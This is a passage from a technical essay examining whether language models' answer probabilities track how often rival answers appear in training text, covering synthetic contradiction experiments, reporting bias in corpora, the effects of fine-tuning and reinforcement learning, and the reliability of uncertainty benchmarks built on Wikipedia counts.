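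Most earlier experiments on contradictory training data instead measured pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong one. When errors vary, this exaggerates the model's preference for the truth. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among ten wrong ones. The correct solution would beat each wrong one by 0.5 to 0.05, so pair accuracy would be 100%, even though the wrong solutions together are as likely as the correct one. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy was 87.4%, which is 37.4 points above chance, compared with 9.0 points for the share above.

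Krestnikov showed the problem by changing the number of false rules behind the errors. With two false rules instead of one, pair accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the correct solution's share stayed at about 48%. The first version of the paper used this increase as its main evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but the current version withdraws that argument.

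The comparison with a single wrong solution is informative for p*, though, because p* assigns a probability to each individual answer. The correct solution and the wrong one occurred equally often in the training text, but the correct one received 77.6% of their combined probability on average. The model could work out the correct solution from what it had learned on other problems, but it could not predict which random error it had seen, so it spread probability over errors that never occurred. Two answers with equal counts can therefore get very unequal probabilities when one fits the rest of the training text better.

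The preference disappeared when a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. The correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall to length, since the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem. It left the correct solution with 55.6% at the largest model size, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

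Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed a similar contrast. Against random errors, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8%. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, so that the models could learn to predict it, the share fell to 43.1% to 44.7%. The counts were equal in both cases. It is unclear whether the models shifted towards the false solutions or just became less sure of the arithmetic.

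Rival facts in ordinary text probably resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors, because writers repeat the same few answers. This is a reason to expect α to be small for questions such as the one about *Frozen*. A study of contradictory facts also supports this. For *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), Pham, Borkakoty and Hou invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each that contradicted each other on one detail, such as the person's university. They trained four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on these biographies and on contradiction-free biographies of 1,000 other people.

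Judging by the number of cases Pham and colleagues analysed, each model gave the second version for about half of the people, between 486 and 503 out of 1,000. This alone doesn't show that the probabilities were even, because a model that was certain of one randomly chosen version for each person would produce the same result. But the entropy of GPT-2 XL's next-token prediction rose towards 1 for contradictory facts, and fell towards 0 in a comparison model that had read only one version. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 with natural logarithms, so the model seems to have given both versions substantial probability.

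### When one answer is more common

Krestnikov also varied the proportions, which comes closest to measuring β. The table shows the results for models with 86 million parameters when each problem appeared with one, two or four random errors.

| Errors per correct solution | Share under frequency matching | Model's share for the correct solution | Same, for solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
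| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

Going from one error to four divides the correct solution's odds in the training text by 4, but the model's odds fell only by a factor of 2.3, from 1.29 to 0.56. This corresponds to a β of about 0.6. For solutions of equal length, β is about 0.8. The models' odds change with frequency, but less than proportionally.

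These values are rough because each row is based on only two trained models and the calculation treats all errors as one answer. Averaging the shares over many problems before calculating the odds also lowers the estimate of β. Individual problems could therefore still have a β of 1, but the experiment shows no sign of sharpening.

The results for a single false rule are pair accuracies, which measure only which solution is more probable, not by how much. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs at 70%, and 90% at 80%. These rates are higher than the frequencies, but that doesn't show that the model's probabilities are too, since a model that gave the false solution a probability of exactly 0.6 every time would prefer it in all the pairs.

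A model's preference varies from problem to problem. If the log odds follow a bell curve, a model with a β of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.7 would prefer the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions are false. So would a model with a β of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The experiment therefore shows that the model follows the majority but can't distinguish proportionality from sharpening.

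### A preference for common words

The frequency of a word can influence a model even when it has nothing to do with the facts. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the list of numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. They found that one direction in this space encodes how common each token is overall. This let them split the model's prediction for a token w into two factors:

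p(w | context) ∝ u(w)^λ × L(w)

Here u(w) is the token's overall frequency in text, and L(w) is the contribution from everything else in the model's final state. The exponent λ plays the same role as β, but for the frequency of single tokens. If λ were 0.2 and one answer began with a token 100 times as common as the other's, that answer would be 2.5 times as probable for that reason alone.

λ falls as the context becomes more informative. It was high at the start of Wikipedia passages and declined as the text went on. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different article partway through, it jumped and then declined again. With the words in random order, it stayed high. Larger models generally had a smaller λ, and for Llama-3.1-70B it became slightly negative late in a passage, which favours rarer words. In 12 of 13 comparisons, models with further training in reasoning or mathematics relied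 on word frequency less than the models they came from.

A fixed β is unlikely even within one model, because a vaguer question should give general word frequency more influence. That influence would also pull probabilities away from p*, which counts statements of a fact regardless of how common the answer's name is elsewhere. This should matter most for small models and short prompts. However, a λ near 0 doesn't prove that word frequency has no influence, since L may also favour common words. The experiments also don't show whether L is proportional to co-occurrence counts.

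### What post-training does to the distribution

Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models falls to nearly 0 on most questions, and that their average KL divergence from p* is substantially higher than that of the base versions. In the formula, this means β has become very large, and a sample of 30 answers is too small to measure a large β well. With a β of 5, a model would give Anna a probability of 0.03, and she would have a 45% chance of not appearing in the sample.

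Parikh traced where this concentration arises, using three series of open models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. After pre-training, each model learns to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and finally learns by reinforcement, from rewards for its own replies. The table gives the average entropy of each version's answers in bits and, in brackets, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' favourites.

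| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 (23%) | 1.35 (54%) | 1.15 (58%) | 1.09 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 (25%) | 1.87 (37%) | 1.49 (43%) | 1.43 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 (5%) | 2.93 (22%) | 2.88 (19%) | 3.00 (18%) |

Supervised fine-tuning produces the largest change in every series. Part of that change is the models learning to answer at all, since some of the base models' replies are not real answers. To avoid this problem, Parikh also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

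In the largest model, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the favourite answer's average share from 0.44 to 0.58. If the other five answers split the rest equally, this would be like raising the base model's probabilities to the power of 1.4, or sampling from it at a temperature of 0.7. Much of the effect therefore looks like a sharpening of the base model's existing preferences.

But fine-tuning can also make new answers common. When prompted 199 times to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. The later stages reduced this to 7% and then 2%. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pre-training, so it moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the fine-tuning examples, which are not included in a count of the pre-training corpus.

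Two DeepSeek models in the census provide the clearest evidence that pre-training counts can't determine a finished model's distribution. Both descend from the same base model, but their most common answers differ in 40 of 96 categories. v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while the later v3.2 did so in only 7. At most one of these distributions can match the frequencies in the text both models learned from.

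Reinforcement learning adds the incentive that Wagner and Abend describe, to put all the probability on the best answer. Suppose a patient's symptoms indicate one disease with a probability of 0.6 and another with 0.4, and a correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1. A model that names the first disease with probability q earns on average

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1. Always naming the first disease gives 0.60, while matching the proportions, with a q of 0.6, gives 0.52.

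When both answers are correct and earn the same reward, as Elsa and Anna should, the reward doesn't favour either. With the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model, the best policy π satisfies

π(a) / π(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp{[r(a) − r(b)] / τ}

where p is the earlier model's distribution, r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Equal rewards would preserve the earlier ratio, but even a small difference can overwhelm it. If Elsa's reward were higher by 0.2 and τ were 0.1, her probability would rise from 0.67 to 0.94.

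The collapse therefore results from what developers reward, and they can change the reward. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list several answers at once and rewarded it for each correct one. On a set of medical cases, it scored 0.79 for covering the correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for a model trained on single answers, but its first answer was less accurate (0.42 compared with 0.50). In another version, the model also learned to attach a confidence to each answer. When several answers can be correct at once, these confidences need not add up to 1, so they are not an answer distribution either.

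Instruction-tuned models can fail to match proportions even when the prompt states them. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) described a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles and asked which colour someone drew. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is 50.2%. For a ratio of 99 to 98, that implies a β of about 570. The order of the colours had more influence on other models, and GPT-4o mini often chose the colour that came first. These are older models, and the task tests how they use numbers in a prompt, not how they learn from a corpus. But the result is another example of tuned models concentrating their probability on one answer when they should divide it.

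### Do larger base models get closer to the counts?

Base models keep much more of the spread across rival answers, so they are a fairer test of the frequentist assumption. Tomov and colleagues compared Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and found that entropy and KL divergence from p* both fell as the models grew. They conclude that larger models capture the true answer distributions more accurately.

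There is another explanation. Let m be the total probability that a model gives to the correct answers, and let q be its distribution over those answers after rescaling them to add up to 1. Then

KL(p* || p) = −ln m + KL(p* || q)

The first term depends only on how often the model is right, and the second depends only on how it divides its probability among the correct answers. Larger models are right more often, so m rises and the first term falls, regardless of how the second changes.

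Suppose a small model answers the *Frozen* question correctly 40% of the time and divides that probability exactly as p* does, which gives a KL divergence of 0.92. A larger model that is correct 95% of the time but outputs Elsa in nine out of ten of its correct answers has a KL divergence of only 0.24, a much better score even though its proportions are worse. The size trend would support proportionality only if the second term also fell, and the published averages don't separate the two terms.

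Proportionality remains untested for base models on rival facts in real text. The artificial experiments suggest that a more common answer gets more probability, and that two equally common, consistently stated answers get about the same. When the counts differ clearly, they are therefore a reasonable basis for guessing which answer a base model will favour, but the experiments don't justify converting counts of 188 and 91 passages into probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

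OLMo models would allow a direct test, since some of their training text is searchable. Researchers could compute the base model's probability for each correct answer without sampling, rescale these probabilities so they add up to 1, and fit β across many questions and several wordings of each.

There is much less reason to expect a match for instruction-tuned models. Developers train them further on other text and for other goals, and two models with the same pre-training can end up favouring different answers. Their distance from p* mainly reflects how much probability they put on a single answer, so it is a poor measure of what they failed to learn from the corpus.

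## Does how often something is written show how often it is true?

People don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between reality and its description in text. They looked up phrases in counts that Google compiled around 2006 from about a trillion words of web text.

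| More common in text | Count | Less common in text | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 | 3.9 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | exhaled | 168,985 | 5.8 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 | 6.3 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 | 15 |
| my/your/his/her eye(s) | 18,455,030 | my/your/his/her spleen | 47,216 | 391 |

Nearly everyone has a spleen, people breathe out about as often as they breathe in, and most races have more losers than winners.

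Let w(a) be how often a happens in the world, and m(a) the average number of times people write about each occurrence. For two outcomes a and b, the ratio of the counts is

n(a) / n(b) = [w(a) / w(b)] × [m(a) / m(b)]

The counts match the world only if m(a) and m(b) are equal. A larger corpus of the same kind raises both by the same factor, so it makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

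The m's can differ enormously. Gordon and Van Durme compared mentions of crashes with US transport statistics for 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash | Share of crashes | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 | 0.002% | 23.0% |

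The mentions are not limited to one country or year, so only the contrast between the rows means much. If we used the shares of mentions as p*, a model that output the exact crash rates would have a KL divergence of 2.07, and one that output the shares of mentions would have 0.

### Why writers leave out the ordinary

Gordon and Van Durme trace much of the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Readers assume that a pencil is yellow and that a man has two legs, so writers mention when a pencil is blue or a man has one leg. Writers also want to be interesting, so they are more likely to write about a plane crash than a flat tyre.

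The bias doesn't always favour the unusual. A scratch on someone's arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it is too trivial to report. Red hair is mentioned far more than you would expect from how common it is, but still less often than brown hair (382,989 mentions to 594,997). So no simple correction works, such as giving more weight to whatever writers mention least. The bias also varies by genre, so an encyclopedia and a newspaper distort the same facts differently.

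A fact that is too obvious to state can still be implied. For example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. This could affect the Wikipedia counts, since the entailment check looks for passages that state the fact. A writer will probably explain what a little-known diabetes drug treats but may assume that readers already know what metformin treats, so a strict check could miss more of the passages about metformin.

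### What colour is a banana?

Colour is a convenient test of reporting bias because people can judge it without reading about it. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked paid online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They rejected workers who did not rate spinach as more than half green, rescaled each worker's ratings for an object to add up to 1, and averaged the results across workers.

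They then estimated the same distributions from text by counting how often each colour came before the object's name and dividing by the total for all 11 colours. This is the same calculation that produces p*, with colours as the answers. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana".

The table shows the average rank correlation between the text and human distributions, and how often the most common colour in text was also people's top choice.

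| Type of object | Google Books: correlation | Google Books: same top colour | Wikipedia: correlation | Wikipedia: same top colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour (carrot) | 0.42 | 44% | 0.27 | 25% |
| A few typical colours (apple) | 0.47 | 30% | 0.29 | 24% |
| Any colour (car) | 0.44 | 34% | 0.31 | 19% |

Writers rarely mention a colour that readers can guess, as Grice's maxim predicts. In Google Books, writers put a colour before 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, but before only 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour.

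Wikipedia, the main source of p*, did worse than Google Books for every type of object. Small counts are probably part of the reason. The median object appears about 10,300 times in Wikipedia, and only 1.5% to 3% of those mentions include a colour. That leaves perhaps 150 to 300 mentions to divide among 11 colours.

The human distributions are also flawed, because they are rescaled ratings. Someone who rates yellow 5 and green 1 for bananas doesn't necessarily mean that yellow bananas are five times as common. The rescaled ratings make carrots only 80% orange, so they probably spread the colours too evenly. This should affect the rank correlations less than it would affect a KL divergence.

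The text counts are also cruder than the Wikipedia counts behind MAQA* and AmbigQA*, since someone who writes "a green banana" isn't claiming that bananas are usually green. But checking whether each passage supports the answer might not help much. If the question were "What is one colour of a banana?", a passage about a green banana would correctly pass the check, because it does support "green" as an answer.

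Paik and colleagues also tested language models of the time, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, by having them complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ___." The models' colour distributions had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the Google Books counts, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgements. Where text and human judgement diverged, the models were closer to the text. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to know what colour things are, but it mildly supports the frequentist assumption as a claim about what models learn.

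### Larger models moved closer to people

A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models. For objects with one typical colour, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM chose the right colour 81% of the time after seeing five examples. The largest GPT-3 model reached 82%, whereas choosing the most common colour in Google Books gives 44%.

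The paper's conclusion that very large models overcome this kind of reporting bias relies mainly on results from prompts that include examples. The table shows PaLM's correlations with people's judgements and with the text counts for all 521 objects.

| Parameters | No examples: people | No examples: text | Five examples: people | Five examples: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
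| 62 billion | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 540 billion | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

With five examples in the prompt, the largest model's answers about typical colours were closer to people's answers than to the text counts. Without examples, they were much closer to the counts, and the correlation with the counts rose with model size. The model clearly had information that the counts lack, but whether it used this information depended on the prompt. Adding examples lowered its correlation with the counts only from 0.62 to 0.60.

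The larger models' answers may also have reflected a different kind of frequency. The prompt asked what colour "most" bananas have, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how writers use words like "most", or remember longer passages that describe an object's typical colour. Such a model's answers would no longer depend on how often two words appear side by side, but they might still depend on how many passages state a fact. Liu and colleagues also had to compare the models with Google Books rather than with the models' own training text.

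### Likely and unlikely events

Colour may be an easy case. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether models give a higher probability to a plausible sentence than to an implausible one with the same words. Some implausible sentences described impossible events, such as "The laptop bought the teacher." Others described events that were only unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny." Random guessing would be right half the time.

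Across five models, accuracy averaged 96% when the alternative was mostly impossible but 78% when it was only unlikely, compared with 100% and 95% for people. Larger models narrowed the gap without closing it. The best of the five, with 30 billion parameters, scored 97% and 84%.

Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one reason language models recognize impossible events more reliably than unlikely ones. Writers almost never describe laptops buying people, so models learn that this doesn't happen, but writers describe unlikely events disproportionately often. The study doesn't test this explanation directly. The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends heavily on its wording. When two sentences had nearly the same meaning, the models' scores for them correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people's plausibility ratings.

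Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. More recent work still finds that frequency influences models' answers. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another. The models were more likely to make mistakes when the correct answer went against the frequency patterns in the data, especially after further training on the task.

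Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that process both images and text. They left out colour because a model can learn a colour once and apply it to different objects. Black shoes and black horses look about equally black, whereas the moments before a game and before an exam have much less in common. In one series of open models, more data and more parameters did not improve judgements about space or time, although the best commercial models did well on both. OpenAI's o1, now an older model, scored 98% on spatial questions and 97% on questions about time, but 65% on questions involving negation.

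Another of their experiments shows how much the content of text depends on the writer's purpose. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the standard instructions for a well-known image dataset, 2% of the captions said that something was absent, and 2% said what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for such information, the figures rose to 52% and 44%.

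### When a better model gets a worse score

If models can learn more about the world than text frequencies show, a reference distribution made from those frequencies may penalise them for it. Suppose 90% of the bananas in shops are yellow and 10% are green. For the question "What is one colour of a banana?", the Google Books ratio gives a p* of 0.81 for green and 0.19 for yellow.

| Prediction (green, yellow) | KL divergence from text | KL divergence from the shops |
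|---|---|---|
| Model that follows text (0.75, 0.25) | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Model that follows the world (0.10, 0.90) | 1.40 | 0 |

A researcher who used the text distribution would conclude that the second model had much more epistemic uncertainty, although its probabilities exactly match how common each colour is. An uncertainty measure that correctly rated the second model as better would also score lower.

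Tomov and colleagues' average results for Gemma 3 show no sign of this, since larger models came closer to p*. But the larger models were also right more often, which could hide movement away from the text proportions on some questions. The colour studies show that the problem is possible, but they don't show that it is common in MAQA* or AmbigQA*.

### Old answers and false ones

Text accumulates, so an answer can stay common after it stops being true. Gordon and Van Durme point out that the many statements calling George Bush the US president should not outweigh the more recent ones naming Barack Obama.

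Suppose writers produce 1,000 passages a year naming the holder of some office, and all of them stay in the corpus. One year after an eight-year term ends, 8,000 passages name the former holder and 1,000 name the new one. If both are on the answer list, p* is 0.89 for the former holder and 0.11 for the new one, and the new one needs eight years in office to catch up. Most people who ask who holds the office want the current holder. A model that answered accordingly, giving the new holder 0.95, would have a KL divergence of about 2.3.

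Wikipedia probably has less of this problem than collections of old web pages, because editors update articles. But its articles also describe the past, so a check that ignores dates may still accept a passage about a former president's time in office.

Old passages can't affect p* if only the current holder is on the list, but the list can go out of date. AmbigQA's answers date from 2020 at the latest, while Tomov and colleagues counted passages in a 2024 release of Wikipedia. If the correct answer changed in between, a model with up-to-date knowledge appears wrong.

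Text also contains false statements, some of them very common. KNEXT, a program that extracts general knowledge from text, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of the false extractions may come from fiction, or from sentences that deny the claim. Repetition is a weak guide to truth even among more ordinary claims. When people judged 480 of KNEXT's claims, they found those extracted only once less acceptable than those extracted more often, but repetition beyond the second extraction made little difference.

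Misconceptions are much less of a problem for p* than outdated answers, because the annotators decide which answers are correct. A model that followed KNEXT's counts would assign a probability of 0.28 to the Sun revolving around the Earth, and would rightly be penalized. This check fails only if the annotators believe the misconception or their sources repeat it.

Controversy can still distort the weights of correct answers. A drug caught up in a scandal will appear in many more passages, and many of them will correctly state what it treats. The check would accept those passages, and the drug's share of p* would rise even if doctors were prescribing it less.

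### Questions with no rate to misstate

Most of the examples of reporting bias above concern things that have a frequency in the world, such as crashes or colours. Many questions in MAQA* and AmbigQA*, such as the one about the fire triangle, are about things that have no such frequency, so there is no true rate for writers' preferences to distort.

Reporting bias also does no harm if p* is meant to be the learner's distribution. Gordon and Van Durme themselves accept that text frequencies are sometimes more useful than real-world ones. For example, a program that analyses grammar needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow.

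These defences work only if nobody interprets the weights as facts about the world. But *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which uses both datasets, calls the entropy of p* "factual uncertainty".

The diabetes question is harder to defend, because the share of patients who take each drug is a real quantity. A new drug can attract trials, reviews and news reports long before many patients take it, while an older one can become too familiar to mention. So p* could be badly wrong about how often patients take each drug, even if every passage were accurate and every drug on the list were a correct answer. Users can't easily filter out such questions, because MAQA* records the wording, search terms, counts and probabilities, but not whether the answers have a real-world rate.

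## What do benchmark results built on corpus frequencies show?

Tomov and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures meant to warn users when a language model doesn't know the answer fail on questions with several right answers. Part of this conclusion follows from a proof that holds for any true answer distribution p*, and the rest depends on the answer lists and the corpus counts.

### Seven measures on three datasets

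An uncertainty measure gives each question a score without access to the correct answers. To evaluate a measure, Tomov and colleagues calculate the KL divergence from p* to the model's distribution for each question. The concordance score is the chance that the measure ranks two questions in the same order as their KL divergences. A random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Four of the measures use the model's answers:

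- Semantic entropy, which comes from Kuhn and colleagues, is the entropy of the answer distribution estimated from 30 samples.
- Maximum sentence probability takes the most probable single wording the search can find and subtracts its probability from 1.
- SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) uses graded similarities between answers instead of strict semantic classes, and gives less weight to words that add little to the meaning.
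- Iterative prompting puts an answer into the prompt and measures how the model reacts, on the theory that a model that knows the facts will ignore a wrong suggestion. It is the only one of the seven designed for questions with several answers.

Two more are probes, small predictors that learn to estimate the KL divergence from the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. One is linear and the other is a small neural network. The last measure treats disagreement between three models as a sign of ignorance. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ as their distributions and p̄ as the average, it is

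MI = ⅓ Σ KL(pᵢ || p̄)

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table gives the range of concordance scores for the three base models. The ensemble combines all three, so it has one score per dataset.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.74–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.58–0.64 |
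| SAR | 0.79–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.66 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural network probe | 0.69–0.73 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

For the instruction-tuned versions, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.55 on MAQA* and 0.57 to 0.60 on AmbigQA*.

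The collapse is clearest on MAQA*, though the linear probe for Qwen scored 0.65 there, the same as on TriviaQA. Most measures do clearly better than chance on AmbigQA*. Tomov and colleagues also tested how well Gemma's semantic entropy separates questions with a KL divergence above ln 1.5 (about 0.41) from the rest. It scored 0.95 on TriviaQA, 0.54 on MAQA* and 0.78 on AmbigQA*. They attribute the good result on AmbigQA* mainly to its many questions for which p* gives one answer nearly all the probability.

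According to the abstract of an earlier version of the work, *Entropy Is Not Enough*, the measures "degrade significantly" on ambiguous data. In the current abstract, they fall to "close-to-random performance". The older wording describes the AmbigQA* results better.

### A proof that needs no corpus

The main theoretical result is that nobody can calculate a model's epistemic uncertainty from its answer distribution alone. Let f be any function that takes a distribution p over K answers and returns a number, as semantic entropy does. Now consider two possible references for the same p:

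- If p* = p, the KL divergence is 0.
- If p* gives all its probability to the answer with the lowest probability in p, the KL divergence is −ln p_min. The smallest of K probabilities that add up to 1 can't exceed 1/K, so this is at least ln K.

Since f(p) depends only on p, it has the same value in both cases and can't equal the KL divergence in both.

A similar argument works for ensembles. However much the three models disagree, p* could equal their average, in which case the ensemble's KL divergence is 0. The proof doesn't cover the probes, because they use the model's activations rather than its answer distribution.

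This result would hold even if every count in MAQA* were wrong. But it is general because it allows p* to be any distribution, and the answer distributions of real questions are more restricted. The proof applies equally to TriviaQA, yet semantic entropy scores as high as 0.91 there.

Entropy works on TriviaQA because the KL divergence there is −ln p(correct answer), which is at least −ln of the model's highest probability. When entropy is high, no answer has a very high probability, so the divergence must be large. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.61 means neither has a probability above 0.70, so the KL divergence is at least −ln 0.70 = 0.36.

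Low entropy is less reliable, because a model can be confident and wrong. But a model that does well on average can't make this mistake often, and Tomov and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let L be the average KL divergence over all questions, s the share of predictions with an entropy below some threshold, and γ the lowest value that the top probability can have in such a prediction. Among these low-entropy predictions, the share with a KL divergence of at most −ln γ is at least

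1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) · s]

Suppose L is 0.5 and 60% of predictions have an entropy of at most 0.20, so their top answer has a probability of about 0.95 or more. The bound is 1 − 0.5 / (3.0 × 0.6) = 0.72, which means at least 72% of these confident predictions have a KL divergence of about 0.05 or less.

When p* is spread evenly over several answers, the relationship reverses, and low entropy indicates a large error. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5 in p*, the KL divergence is 0 for a prediction of (0.50, 0.50) and 0.83 for a prediction of (0.95, 0.05). In a dataset that mixes both kinds of question, the two relationships can partly cancel out.

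In the experiments, the scores fall as the entropy of p* rises, and many measures rank the most ambiguous questions in the wrong order more often than the right one. So entropy is hard to interpret without already knowing how ambiguous the question is. Measuring how much this matters on real questions requires a p*.

### Missing answers and the 0.01 floor

A sample of 30 answers often leaves out some of the correct ones. An answer with a probability of 0 would make the KL divergence infinite, so Tomov and colleagues give each missing answer a probability of 0.01. This rule affects the measured divergence more than the corpus counts do.

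In the *Frozen* question, p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that gives each of them 0.50 has a KL divergence of 0.06. If a model never names Anna in 30 samples, Anna's term is 0.33 ln(0.33 / 0.01) = 1.15 and Elsa's is −0.27. The total is 0.89, about 15 times the first model's divergence.

More generally, let M be the share of p* that belongs to missing answers. Ignoring a small correction for rescaling,

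KL(p* || p) = M ln 100 + Σ p*(y) ln [1 / p(y)] − H(p*)

where the sum covers only the answers in the sample. Since ln 100 is 4.6, the first term quickly becomes the largest.

Tomov and colleagues explain the rule with an example in which p* gives heat 0.30, fuel 0.34 and oxygen 0.36. The model gives heat and oxygen 0.40 each and carbon, a wrong answer, 0.20. Its KL divergence is 1.07, and replacing p* with equal shares lowers this only to 1.05. If the model had answered "fuel" instead of "carbon", the divergence would be 0.06. For this model, the divergence depends far more on whether fuel appears in the sample than on how often Wikipedia mentions it.

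Whether an answer appears in the samples is partly luck. An answer with probability 0.05 is absent from 30 samples 21% of the time, and one with probability 0.02 is absent 55% of the time. If we use each answer's share of the samples as its probability, a model whose other answers are all Elsa has a KL divergence of 0.31 when Anna appears twice, 0.51 when she appears once and 0.89 when she doesn't appear.

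A listed answer can also be counted as missing because the model worded it differently. If the program that compares answers fails to match "Rajaji" with "C. Rajagopalachari", the listed answer gets 0.01 even though the model gave it. If this happens to 5% of listed answers, the chance that a question contains such an error is 5% with one listed answer and 19% with four. The measured divergence is therefore less reliable on questions with several answers, for reasons unrelated to corpus frequency.

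The counts matter for models that repeat a single answer, as the instruction-tuned ones mostly do. A model that always says Elsa has a KL divergence of 0.89, and one that always says Anna has one of 2.45. Both have an entropy of 0, so semantic entropy can't rank them, and both name a princess correctly every time. Tuned models therefore score low partly because a correct but repeated answer counts as an error.

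### Could errors in p* explain the low scores?

Random errors in p* would push the score of even a perfect measure towards 0.5. This makes the comparison between datasets unfair, because p* is almost exact for TriviaQA but estimated for the other two.

TriviaQA also has some errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous. Semantic entropy still does well on TriviaQA, so a moderate number of wrong references is not enough to ruin a score.

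We can estimate how bad the errors would have to be. Let c be the score that a measure would get against the true KL divergence, and r the chance that the measured divergence puts two questions in the same order as the true one. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the observed score is

S = cr + (1 − c)(1 − r)

because the two rankings agree when both are right or both are wrong. Gemma 12B's semantic entropy scores 0.91 on TriviaQA. If its true score were the same on the other datasets, r would have to be 0.56 to produce the observed 0.55 on MAQA*, and 0.70 to produce 0.66 on AmbigQA*. Errors in p* could therefore explain the whole collapse on MAQA* only if the measured divergence were almost useless for ranking questions.

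The results for smaller models make this unlikely. The table gives the scores of semantic entropy for four sizes of Gemma 3.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The smallest model scores 0.69 on MAQA*, which it could not do if p* were pure noise. Even a perfect measure would need an r of at least 0.69 to reach that score. If r is 0.69, the 12-billion-parameter model's true score is at most 0.63, still far below its 0.91 on TriviaQA.

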